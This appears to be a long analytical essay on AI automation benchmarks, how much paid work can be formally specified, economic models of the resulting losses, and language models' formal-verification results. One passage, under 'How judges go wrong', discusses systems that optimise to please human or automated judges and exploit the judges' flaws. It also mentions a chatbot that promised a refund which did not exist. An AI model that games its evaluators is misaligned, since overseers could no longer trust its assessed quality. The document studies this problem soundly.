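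When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a Center for AI Safety update covered by Import AI (2026) in July, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The benchmark has 240 projects, so the margin of error on the top score is about 5 percentage points either way, and the increase is much too large to be chance.

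Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page also describes sensible ways to handle failure. A project with a missing or corrupt file counts as one the client wouldn't accept. When the benchmark calculates how much money an agent saves, it treats the cost of a failed project as infinite, which makes the saving on that project 0% and leaves the rest of the average unaffected. Another measure adds up the dollar value of the projects an agent completes, which is close to coverage by value.

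All 15 entries on the leaderboard are agents built on neural networks, and GDPval was likewise designed for frontier models. So these benchmarks provide a way to grade an analyzable system on professional work, but no evidence of how well one would do. ELIZA would presumably score zero on the Remote Labor Index, since it can't do tasks such as making a 3D model of a ring, and Steerling-8B might not do much better. It would be more interesting to test a system that combined hand-written rules with conventional design software. The AI agents also use ordinary software for some of their work, since they have access to more than 30 professional programs.

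Neither benchmark covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do the occupation. The Remote Labor Index also excludes work that involves talking to clients, such as customer service, so it leaves out tasks like the letter to the grieving customer.

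The research organisation Epoch AI has graded models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the marks in October 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can earn most of the marks and still produce work that an employer wouldn't accept, so anyone comparing analyzable and black-box systems would have to state which standard the judges used.

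### How judges go wrong

Judges often rely on style. In the Finnish Turing test, many of them took colloquial language as a sign of a human, and when they judged mainly on language they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they probed for known limits of language models. Appearance can also mislead people who judge professional work. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom for the Remote Labor Index, but it had made it with an image generator. The actual 3D model was crude, as anyone who opened the file could see.

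Judges also disagree with one another. LLaMa-3.1 with a persona fooled 45% of the students and 65% of the Prolific participants. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among its evaluators, but nearly every project failed when the benchmark launched. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects without looking at them would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often evaluators agree on borderline work.

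So far, AI judges have done worse than people. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that matched human evaluators on older models but overrated two new ones. It gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for spoken conversation, people classified 73% of the dialogues correctly, while nine AI judges averaged 45%.

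A more serious worry is that developers train black-box models to please judges. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, argue that human raters and automated judges both fail when a system optimises hard enough against them. They start with a simple model in which a system writes N answers and submits the one the judge likes best. If the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, and both follow a standard bell curve, then

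expected true quality = ρ × expected judge's score

The judge's favourite of 100 answers scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and true quality is 0.5, the favourite's true quality is about 1.25 standard deviations above average, so the judge overestimates the improvement by a factor of two.

Real judges can do worse than this, because a system may find and exploit their specific flaws. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments, a program searched for short pieces of code that would turn given inputs into the right outputs. When it chose among 2,048 candidates by running them, its choice got 83% of the outputs right, compared with 10% when it used a learned judge that looked only at surface features. This judge was deliberately shallow and wasn't a person, so the result doesn't show how easily a model could fool an experienced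 customer service manager.

This bias probably exaggerates the gap between analyzable and black-box systems. Developers have spent years training language models on human preferences to produce text people like to read, while ELIZA's rules have had no such training. Judges may therefore overrate the language model's reply even when they compare the two fairly.

As a partial remedy, judges can check facts before they grade, and they can grade again once the consequences are clear, such as after an airline has refused to pay a refund that its chatbot promised.

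The remaining errors matter, but they are much smaller than the error of leaving the entry blank. In the ten-task example, suppose judges gave the analyzable system 20 out of 100 on each of the seven open-ended tasks, where the black-box model scores 70. The overall gap would be 35.9 points. If the judges were wrong by 10 points in either direction on all seven tasks, the true gap would be between 28.9 and 42.9. That range is wide, but grading errors could not plausibly be large enough to bring the true gap down to the 3 points that result from leaving those tasks out.

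A system that is allowed to release only verified outputs can still respond to the grieving customer. It could send a fixed message that passes the conversation to a member of staff. Judges can compare that message with a chatbot's reply, and some might prefer the fixed message.

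## How much paid work can be formally specified?

Human judges could measure how badly a country's analyzable systems do work that nobody can specify, but not how much of that work there is. So far we have only Dalrymple's guess that specifiable tasks generate 5 to 12% of GDP. Economists have data that might lead to a better estimate. They have been sorting paid work by what machines can do for more than twenty years, and some of their ratings cover nearly every occupation in the United States.

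### Routine tasks

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Its examples include monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. A task is nonroutine if people don't understand its rules well enough to write them as code. Driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque are nonroutine in this sense.

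The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A driver's skill, for example, involves more than knowing the theory of how a car works. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor argues that Polanyi's remark anticipated much of the history of computerization. Programmers could automate bookkeeping because bookkeepers could explain how they did it.

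To measure routine work, Autor and his co-authors used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which US government examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. They chose five of the scales as stand-ins for kinds of task. They then ranked jobs from 0 to 100 on each scale, using the jobs people held in 1960, so that the average worker in 1960 stood at 50. The last column shows how far the average had moved between 1970 and 1998:

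| Kind of task | Scale used as a stand-in | Change in rank, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, mental | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine, manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Nonroutine, analytic | Mathematical reasoning | +6.8 |
| Nonroutine, interactive | Directing, controlling and planning | +11.5 |
| Nonroutine, manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Fell |

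Americans moved out of routine occupations and into analytic and managerial ones. The shift was concentrated in industries that adopted computers quickly, and it was small in the 1960s, before most of those industries had computers. Autor and colleagues calculate that their model explains 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

They also checked whether industries with more routine work in 1960 went on to use more computers. The average industry's routine share in this test was 40% because of how the researchers built the measure. They had adjusted all five scales to have the same average, and two of the five are routine, so the share had to come out at about two-fifths, whatever people did at work. With three routine scales out of six, it would have been about half. The figure therefore doesn't show that 40% of work was routine. The test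 still worked reasonably well. An industry with a routine share ten points higher than another's in 1960 ranked about 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997, although routine work explained only a tenth of the variation between industries.

These data can show which jobs are more routine and how the mix has changed, but not what share of all work is routine. Some of the proxies are also imprecise. Finger dexterity, for example, is a proxy for routine work, but surgeons need a great deal of it, and hardly anyone would call surgery routine.

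Routine work is work whose procedure people can write down, so even a perfect measure of it would only partly show how much work has a result that can be specified. City driving is nonroutine because nobody can write out how a driver sees, yet an automatic brake has a simple safety specification. Reading a cheque is harder to specify because nobody has defined in logic which handwritten marks count as a seven.

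If a task has a complete set of written rules, a checker can at least confirm that the output matches what the rules produce, though the rules may be bad. The share of work that is routine in this sense, if anyone measured it, would therefore be a rough lower limit on the share that people can specify.

### Ratings of suitability for machine learning

Machine learning gets around Polanyi's problem by learning from examples, so economists needed a new way to sort tasks. In *What can machine learning do?*, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) proposed eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. The third is that the task provides clear feedback, with clearly definable goals and metrics. They explain that people must be able to describe the goal, even if they can't say how best to reach it.

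This is close to asking for a task specification. One of their examples is software that designs a heat exchanger to meet set requirements for weight, strength and cooling rate. The software needs well-specified properties and a simulator that can evaluate each design, much as a verifier needs a specification and a world model.

Other criteria favour quite different tasks. The fifth is that nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision, and the sixth is that the task tolerates errors and has "no need for provably correct or optimal solutions". Aircraft control software would do badly on both, even though it is among the best candidates for formal verification.

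Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, turned the criteria into 23 statements and had online workers rate how well each applied to 2,069 work activities, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The activities came from O\*NET, the government database that succeeded the *Dictionary*. The researchers used these scores to rate 18,156 tasks in 964 occupations. The average task scored 3.47, and half of all tasks fell between 3.25 and 3.68.

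The scores are bunched partly because averaging 23 answers hides the differences between them. Suppose we used only two statements, one about clear goals and one about tolerance for error. A flight controller's work might score 5 and 1, and choosing background music for a shop might score 1 and 5. Both average 3, although only the controller's work has a goal we could write down.

An occupation can score high for suitability even if nobody could write a task specification for the whole job. Concierges (3.90) and funeral directors (3.89) were at the top of the list, and massage therapists came last, at 2.78. Yet funeral directors have to comfort the bereaved, and nobody has formally specified how to do that.

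The ratings for the clear-goals statement alone would be more useful, but a clear goal can still be the wrong one. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell suggest that a chatbot could learn from sales transcripts which answers are most likely to lead to a sale. Sales are easy to record, but by that measure Air Canada's chatbot would have succeeded when it promised a refund that didn't exist, provided the customer bought a ticket.

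The rubric is also out of date. According to MIT's *Reinventing Jobs*, one question asked whether a task requires wide-ranging conversation, which in 2018 was a reasonable sign that the task might not suit machine learning. Language models now hold such conversations routinely. The question would still belong in a rubric about formal specification, because conversation is still as hard to specify.

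The finding that occupations are too coarse a unit does carry over. In the congressional testimony *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, Brynjolfsson (2019) said that a typical radiologist's job has 26 distinct tasks, from reading medical images to counselling patients. Asking whether radiology as a whole can be specified would mix these tasks together.

### Patents, exposure and use

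Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, compared job descriptions with the text of patents instead of using raters. He extracted pairs of verbs and objects, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the patents and looked for similar pairs in each occupation's tasks. For AI, he extracted about 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*. The more an occupation's tasks overlap with a technology's patents, the more exposed Webb considers the occupation to that technology.

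Using patents, Michael Webb found that the jobs exposed to robots are mostly low-wage, those exposed to software are middle-wage, and those exposed to AI are high-wage and "nonroutine". If software patents are a fair guide to where people can write explicit rules, they can't do so for most of the best-paid work. That would lower the specifiable share of pay relative to the specifiable share of working time, at least when comparing middle-wage with high-wage jobs.

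But patents only roughly indicate which tasks can be formally specified. The verb-noun pair "assess claim" could match a program that compares two dates using rules anyone could check, or a neural network that evaluates photographs of a dented car without such rules.

Another measure is how much language models could speed work up. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou and colleagues, counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. People and GPT-4 both rated the tasks. The ratings are for models of the GPT-3.5 generation, so they probably understate what current models can do. The paper treats exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact and doesn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

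Occupations that rely on programming and writing tended to be more exposed to language models, while those that rely on science and critical thinking tended to be less exposed. The first result counts against using exposure to measure specifiability, because language models save time both on tasks with an exact specification, such as writing a program that sorts a list, and on tasks with none, such as writing an essay.

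Researchers can also look at what people already ask AI to do. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) describes two such projects from 2025, one matching requests to Claude with O\*NET's task statements and the other matching requests to ChatGPT with O\*NET's work activities. These data show where people find black-box models useful. Requests for a condolence letter and requests to fix a sorting program both count as use, so frequent use is weak evidence of whether anyone could check the answer formally.

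### Acemoglu's hard tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu comes closest to the distinction we need. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimates AI's effect on productivity with a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that lets him add up savings on individual tasks:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI affected tasks that account for 5% of the economy's value and made them 13% cheaper, for example, productivity would rise by 0.65%. Using existing estimates of exposure to AI and cost savings, Acemoglu calculates a productivity gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years.

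He then argues that even this estimate may be too high, because the early evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn. In hard tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the context, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for these tasks lowers his estimate to less than 0.53%.

We can use the two figures to see how large the hard share would have to be. Let H be the hard tasks' share of the affected work, and let k be the saving on a hard task as a fraction of the saving on an easy one. Then

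0.53 = 0.66 × (1 − H × (1 − k))

If AI saves nothing on hard tasks (k = 0), H is about 20%. If it saves a quarter as much as on easy tasks, H is about 26%, and if it saves half as much, H is about 39%. So at least a fifth of the affected work must be hard for the estimate to fall this far.

Acemoglu's split does not show that the other four-fifths can be specified. It covers only tasks that he expects AI to affect within ten years, which leaves out most of the economy. It is also based on how easy tasks are to learn, and a language model can easily learn some tasks that have no specification, such as writing ordinary customer service emails.

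A task can have an objective measure of success and still lack a formal specification. For example, whether a patient recovers is fairly objective, and a hospital can record recoveries and train a system on them. But to verify a treatment before giving it, someone would need a world model of the patient detailed enough to predict recovery.

None of these studies asked anyone to write a specification, or even judge whether one could be written. A small example shows what that judgment might involve.

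### A claims handler's week

Suppose an insurance claims handler works 40 hours a week on five tasks. The ratings, hours and costs below are invented. Each task's hourly cost is what the insurer would pay someone to do only that task.

| Task | Which formal specification could someone write? | Hours | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the policy was in force on the day of the accident | Task specification | 4 | $18 |
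| Calculate the payment | Task specification | 4 | $18 |
| Negotiate a price with a repair shop | Safety specification only | 8 | $30 |
| Explain decisions to claimants | Neither | 14 | $30 |
| Decide from statements and photographs who was at fault | Neither | 10 | $40 |

The first task compares three dates. The second has a formula. For approved repair costs c, a deductible d (the part the customer pays) and a policy limit L, a simple policy pays

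min(max(c − d, 0), L)

With costs of $3,000, a deductible of $500 and a limit of $10,000, the payment is $2,500. Any other answer is wrong.

For the negotiation, the insurer can write a rule that the handler never agrees to more than a set amount, but that doesn't define a good deal, because the cheapest shop may do poor work. Explaining a refusal to an upset claimant raises the same problems as Air Canada's chatbot. Deciding who was at fault mostly means turning two people's conflicting stories into facts.

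The specifiable share depends heavily on how we add these up:

| Weighting | Has a task specification | Has at least a safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| Each task counts once | 40% | 60% |
| By hours | 20% | 40% |
| By cost | 12% | 32% |

Counting tasks gives the highest figure here because the easily specified tasks are short and cheap. It is also the easiest figure to distort. If the job description listed "check the start date" and "check the end date" separately, half of the tasks would have a task specification, although the handler would be doing the same work. Weighting by hours or cost avoids this distortion.

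Real pay data are less detailed than this example. The handler earns a single wage for the whole job, and if we apply that wage to every task, weighting by pay gives the same result as weighting by hours. Pay then matters only when we compare occupations, such as claims handlers with lawyers. For part of their analysis, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock instead weighted tasks by O\*NET's ratings of how important each one is to the job. A task can be rated as important even if it takes only five minutes a week.

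The tasks also depend on one another. A verified program can calculate the payment correctly from approved costs that are far too high. The proof covers only the arithmetic, so a fair settlement still depends on the tasks that nobody specified.

### A study that could settle the figure

A better estimate would start with a random sample of O\*NET tasks, in which each task's chance of selection is proportional to the pay that goes to it. To estimate that pay, researchers would need to ask workers how they divide their time. The sample would have to be fairly large. If the true share is 10%, a sample of 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish 5% from 12%. With 400 tasks, the margin is about 3 points.

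For each task, a team with an experienced worker and a specialist in formal methods would try to write a safety specification, a task specification, and any world model they need. The teams need to write these out because a task may seem easy to specify until someone tries. Even the thermostat's specification turned out to be subtle. The teams would get a fixed budget, perhaps a week per task. The researchers could repeat some tasks with a much larger budget, closer to what Dalrymple's estimate assumes.

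To test the specifications, other workers would then grade a mixture of good results, bad results and results designed to satisfy the specification while doing the job badly. They would not see the checker's decisions. A specification would pass if the checker's decisions matched the workers' grades about as often as the workers' grades matched one another. GDPval could supply some of the material for office work.

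This would be expensive, so researchers might use it to calibrate a cheaper survey. The suitability ratings were developed in a similar way. *How Will Machine Learning Transform the Labor Market?* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Tambe, 2019) describes how machine learning experts validated the rubric and a team at MIT tried it on a representative set of tasks before online workers rated the rest. Ten people scored each activity, according to *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. A survey about specifications would be worth extending only if raters could predict which tasks the teams had managed to specify.

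Changing the raters can change the results. Task scores ranged from 2.38 to 4.48 in the 2018 ratings, and from 2.13 to 4.0 in a later round that used workers from a different website, a revised rubric and better quality control. A survey about specifications should therefore report how often its raters agree.

Raw agreement would be misleading. If two raters each labelled a random tenth of tasks as specifiable, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

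κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose a second rater looks at the claims handler's tasks and accepts every rating but the first. The rater changes that one to "neither" because some customers pay late and an insurer may have led them to believe they were still covered, so dates alone can't settle whether the policy was in force.

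The two raters now agree on four tasks out of five. Chance agreement is 36%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.69, which many researchers would consider good. But their one disagreement, about late payments, has lowered the share of the job with a task specification, weighted by cost, from 12% to 6%. That drop covers most of Dalrymple's range.

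## How does a missing share of tasks turn into a competitive loss?

Suppose researchers ran that study and found that people can specify 10% of paid work. A country that used only analyzable approaches couldn't tell from this figure how much it would lose. If people kept doing the other 90%, the country would be poorer than a rival with black-box models, but only by a limited amount. If nobody could do the other 90%, the country might lose half its output or all of it, depending on how much the tasks rely on one another.

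### When people do the rest

Suppose a job needs 100 hours of human work at a cost of 1 per hour, and a machine can do an hour's worth of work for 0.1. An analyzable system that covers 10 of the hours reduces the cost to 90 + 1 = 91. A black-box model that covers 60 reduces it to 40 + 6 = 46, so the job costs the developer with the analyzable system about twice as much. If the black-box model covers all 100 hours, the job costs 10 with it, and the developer with the analyzable system pays 9.1 times as much.

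In general, if the two systems cover shares a and b of the hours, and machine work costs m times as much as human work, the ratio is

(1 − a(1 − m)) / (1 − b(1 − m))

Here is the ratio for an analyzable system that always covers 10 hours:

| Hours the black-box model covers | Cost ratio if m = 0.1 | Cost ratio if m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 90 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 90 |

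The analyzable system is equally good in every row. The gap widens because the rival covers more of the tasks, and it widens fastest at the end, when the rival's last human hours disappear. If machine work were free, the ratio in the bottom row would be infinite, but the analyzable system would still cost only 90 more, because that is what people charge for the remaining hours.

This case fits the view that the gap is a share of economic value. The analyzable system covers 10% of the job and cuts the cost of each hour it covers by 90%, so it saves 9% of the job's total cost, as in Acemoglu's formula.

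The calculation assumes that handing work between people and machines costs nothing. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a June 2026 theory paper, argues that the share of steps AI can do is a misleading guide when the steps depend on one another, because their arrangement also matters. Suppose each handover takes half an hour of someone's time. If the 10 covered hours form a single block in the middle of the job, there are two handovers and the cost rises from 91 to 92. If they are ten separate one-hour steps, there are 20 handovers and the cost rises to 101, more than the cost of doing everything by hand.

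### When nobody can do the rest

People can't always take over the tasks that an AI system can't do. If a rival's models can search millions of lines of code for security flaws overnight, no affordable number of employees could do the same. The loss then depends on how well other work can make up for the missing work.

Economists measure how readily buyers substitute one thing for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one thing rises by 1% relative to another, the amount people buy of it relative to the other falls by about σ percent. Two brands of tea might have a σ of 5 or more. Left and right shoes have a σ close to zero, because people want equal numbers of each whatever they cost.

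Suppose an economy has n equally important tasks, and y₁ to yₙ are the amounts of each that get done. A standard formula for total output is

Y = (y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Apart from a constant, this is the same family of averages that Fourati used for test scores, with p = (σ − 1)/σ. Fourati had to choose p, but economists can estimate σ from what people buy and what firms produce.

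Now suppose the economy has a budget of B hours, and each hour produces one unit of any task. For σ above 1, we can work out what a missing share costs in three steps:

1. With all n tasks available, the best plan is to split the budget evenly, so each task gets B/n. Output is n^(σ/(σ−1)) × B/n, which simplifies to B × n^(1/(σ−1)).
2. If only a share s of the tasks is available, there are sn of them. Moving the whole budget onto those tasks gives B × (sn)^(1/(σ−1)).
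3. Dividing the second result by the first leaves s^(1/(σ−1)), the fraction of output that remains.

| σ | Output left at 10% coverage | At 50% coverage | At 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Almost none | 0.1% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| 10 | 77% | 93% | 99% |

At σ = 2, the fraction of output lost equals the missing share, so the value view is exactly right. The missing tasks matter less at higher values of σ, so it is more reasonable to leave them out of the comparison. The loss becomes total as σ falls towards 1.

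The hours budgeted for the missing tasks also have to move to the covered ones. If they went to waste, the fraction left would be s^(σ/(σ−1)). At 10% coverage and σ = 5, that is under 6% instead of 56%.

A high σ between tasks helps a developer with missing tasks, but a high σ between its product and a rival's hurts it. In the example with people as the fallback, one developer's costs were about twice the other's. If both sell at cost and the σ between their products is 5, the more expensive one sells about a thirtieth as much as the other. A finite cost gap can therefore put a company out of business. A country with the same gap would keep producing, though its people would be poorer than its rival's.

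### The price of something nobody sells

Statisticians are missing a similar piece of data when a new product goes on sale. They need last year's price to measure how the cost of living has changed, but the product wasn't sold last year. In 1940, John Hicks suggested using the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it, now known as the reservation price.

Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, estimated this price for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. The estimate was only about twice the actual price, probably because shoppers could buy other kinds of Cheerios instead. Even so, Hausman calculated that ignoring new brands might make the official price index for cereal about 25% too high, or about 20% if manufacturers use new brands to raise the prices of their existing ones.

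A reservation price can also be infinite. Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, consider a product whose buyers always want at least a little of it, however much it costs. The quantity they buy at price p is k/p^σ. No finite price brings this to zero, yet if σ is above 1, losing the product costs buyers only a finite amount:

loss as a share of total spending = (the product's share of spending) / (σ − 1)

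Suppose σ is 2 and an agency sells 100 letters at a price of 1. It would sell one letter at a price of 10, and a hundredth of a letter at a price of 100. Customers value the 100 letters at 100 more than they pay. Only 10 of that extra value comes from what they would pay above a price of 10, and only 1 from what they would pay above 100, because they would buy so little at those prices. If σ were 1, each tenfold increase in price would add the same amount, so the total would have no limit.

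Even if no amount of money will buy some kind of work from an analyzable system, the loss is infinite only if that work also has no good substitutes.

*New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices* (Feenstra, 1994) shows how to include new products in a price index without estimating a reservation price. The calculation uses only σ and the share of spending that goes to the new products. It leads to the formula from the three steps above, but with s as a share of spending rather than of the number of tasks. Diewert and Feenstra calculate that buyers who lost a product that takes 10% of spending would need about 11% more money to make up for the loss if σ is 2, and 2.7% more if σ is 5.

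The formula requires the share of spending that would go to specifiable tasks in an economy that already had unrestricted AI, so Dalrymple's 5 to 12% of today's GDP doesn't fit it.

The formula may also exaggerate the loss, because it assumes an infinite reservation price, which Diewert and Feenstra consider unrealistically high. When they applied it to frozen orange juice in one shop near Chicago, the estimated benefit of new varieties was about six times as large as with a more flexible demand curve.

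### When one undone task holds back the rest

The comparison to breakfast cereals makes analyzable approaches look better than they are, because someone who can't buy one cereal can eat another. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* treats the products people consume as highly substitutable but the inputs firms use as complementary, meaning each input is worth more when the others are present. For example, a house without wiring isn't worth much, however good its plumbing is.

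Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named this kind of production after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made the O-rings malfunction. In Kremer's model, each task has a quality q, the fraction of the product's full value that survives that task. The qualities multiply:

expected output ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

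Ten tasks each done at 95% quality give about 60% of full value. If nine tasks are done perfectly and the tenth isn't done at all, the product is worth nothing. Extra effort on the nine doesn't help because, in the model, quantity can't replace quality, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

Some flaws are less serious. Kremer also mentions slightly imperfect clothes that sell at half price. A missing task might likewise halve a product's value instead of destroying it.

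Firms depend on one another in the same way. About half of what firms produce goes to other firms as inputs, according to *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2010). If every firm became 1% less productive, each would also receive fewer inputs, and the total loss would be 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, or about 2%.

Reliability also multiplies across tasks, which helps analyzable systems. Suppose the 100-hour job consists of ten equal tasks and costs 100 to do by hand. A black-box model does all ten for 10 and gets each one right 97% of the time, so the whole job succeeds 74% of the time. Verified software does three of them perfectly and people do the other seven at 99%, so the job costs 73 and succeeds 93% of the time. If a failure only means starting again, the black-box model is far cheaper. If each failure causes more than about 320 of damage, combining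 verified software with people is the better choice.

### Why weak links don't make the loss total

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the whole economy as a chain of such weak links. They use the output formula above with σ = 0.3, partly because estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers are nearly always below 1. As further evidence, they note that chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. When something gets vastly cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, other things are probably the bottleneck.

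The formula s^(1/(σ−1)) fails when σ is below 1 because it leaves the missing tasks out of the sum. For 10% coverage and σ = 0.3, it gives 27, which would mean that an economy produces 27 times as much when nobody does 90% of its tasks. Leaving out an undone task is harmless when σ is above 1, since the task adds zero to the sum anyway. When σ is below 1, each task's exponent is negative, so leaving a task out treats it as if it were done infinitely well. An undone task actually makes the sum infinite and output zero.

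If nobody can do the missing tasks and σ is below 1, a system with 99% coverage would produce nothing, so the people who call the gap total are right.

It is hard to see how this could happen to a whole economy, though. People already do every task that today's output depends on, so none of that output requires a task that only a black-box model can do. A new product could require one, such as a drug that no human team could design, and a country without black-box models might have to do without that product. People could also lose the ability to do some work if they stopped training for it after machines took over, but a country that never handed that work to machines would have less reason to stop training.

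When people do remain available, weak links can make the competitive loss smaller, because they hold back the rival too. Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share x of GDP and nothing else changes. Output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, making a third of GDP infinitely productive raises output by less than a fifth. Software is about 2% of GDP, so making it infinitely productive adds only 2% to output if σ is 0.5.

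We can use the formula to compare two countries. One has analyzable systems that are infinitely productive on 10% of its GDP, and the other has black-box models that are infinitely productive on a larger share. The table gives the second country's output as a multiple of the first's:

| Share of GDP the black-box models cover | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 9 |
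| 99% | 6.9 | 90 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

In these figures, every worker stays on the same task. If workers moved from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, and all tasks were equally important, the first entry would be 3.2 instead of 1.4. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) describe a similar effect within a single job. If software takes over one of a worker's ten tasks, the worker has 11% more time for each of the other nine. If the extra time makes each of those 1% better, and the tasks' qualities multiply, the finished work is about 9% better.

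As with the 100-hour job, most of the competitive loss comes when the rival automates its last few tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects the same pattern to delay the large gains from AI, because growth accelerates only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. For example, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that Jones's scenarios automate work too slowly and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. If that is right, a country with only analyzable systems would fall far behind much sooner.

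A single σ is also a crude summary. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, uses one constant number for how well human and AI work combine, although the real patterns are likely to be much richer and to change over time, according to its documentation. Some missing tasks will matter far more than others. Fortune (2026) describes a Yale economist's distinction between "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, and less important work that people may keep. Energy production is one example of bottleneck work, and power grids are among the best candidates for verified control. If analyzable systems could handle the bottlenecks and most of the missing tasks were like condolence letters, a country could lose little economic output despite low coverage.

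### A country that stops adding tasks

The closest historical evidence is a thought experiment by Jones and Tonetti, who ask what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. By their estimate, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and about 81% by 2023. With the list of automated tasks frozen, at least 87% of productivity growth over the period would have disappeared. Productivity would have risen by about 12% at most, instead of reaching 2.4 times its 1950 level.

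The exact figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each decade, a step they call "heroic". It also depends on σ, and with σ = 0.1 the lost share falls to 57%. That is still more than half of the growth, and the loss comes entirely from keeping the list fixed. A country limited to analyzable approaches would be in a similar position if the set of tasks that people can specify never grew.

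## Can more tasks be given a formal specification?

Whether more tasks can be given a formal specification depends on the ability to satisfy existing specifications and the ability to write new ones that capture what people want. Since 2025, AI models have become very good at satisfying specifications. They do worse in tests of writing them, even though most of those tests use problems already stated precisely in English.

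### Satisfying a given specification

Vericoding means having a language model write a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) provides 12,504 specifications for testing this. One of them is for a program that adds two numbers written in binary. It requires only that the result is a valid binary number whose value equals the sum of the two inputs, and leaves open how the program carries digits. A proof checker accepts or rejects the model's program and proof. After a rejection, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with up to five attempts on most tasks.

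The tasks are written in Dafny, Lean and Verus, an extension of the programming language Rust. Automatic solvers handle much of the routine reasoning in Dafny and Verus, while in Lean the writer has to guide more of the proof. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, quoted success rates of 82% for Dafny, 44% for Rust and 27% for Lean. These figures date from September 2025 and count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

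The low figure for Lean depended heavily on the test conditions. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks. Under roughly the original rules, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them, barely more than the 22.5% GPT-5 had solved in 2025. When GPT-5.4 was allowed to reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search a library of proven results, with up to 50 calls to the model per task, it solved 95.0%. On the hardest group, which involves arithmetic on very large numbers, its score rose from 9.7% to 87.1%.

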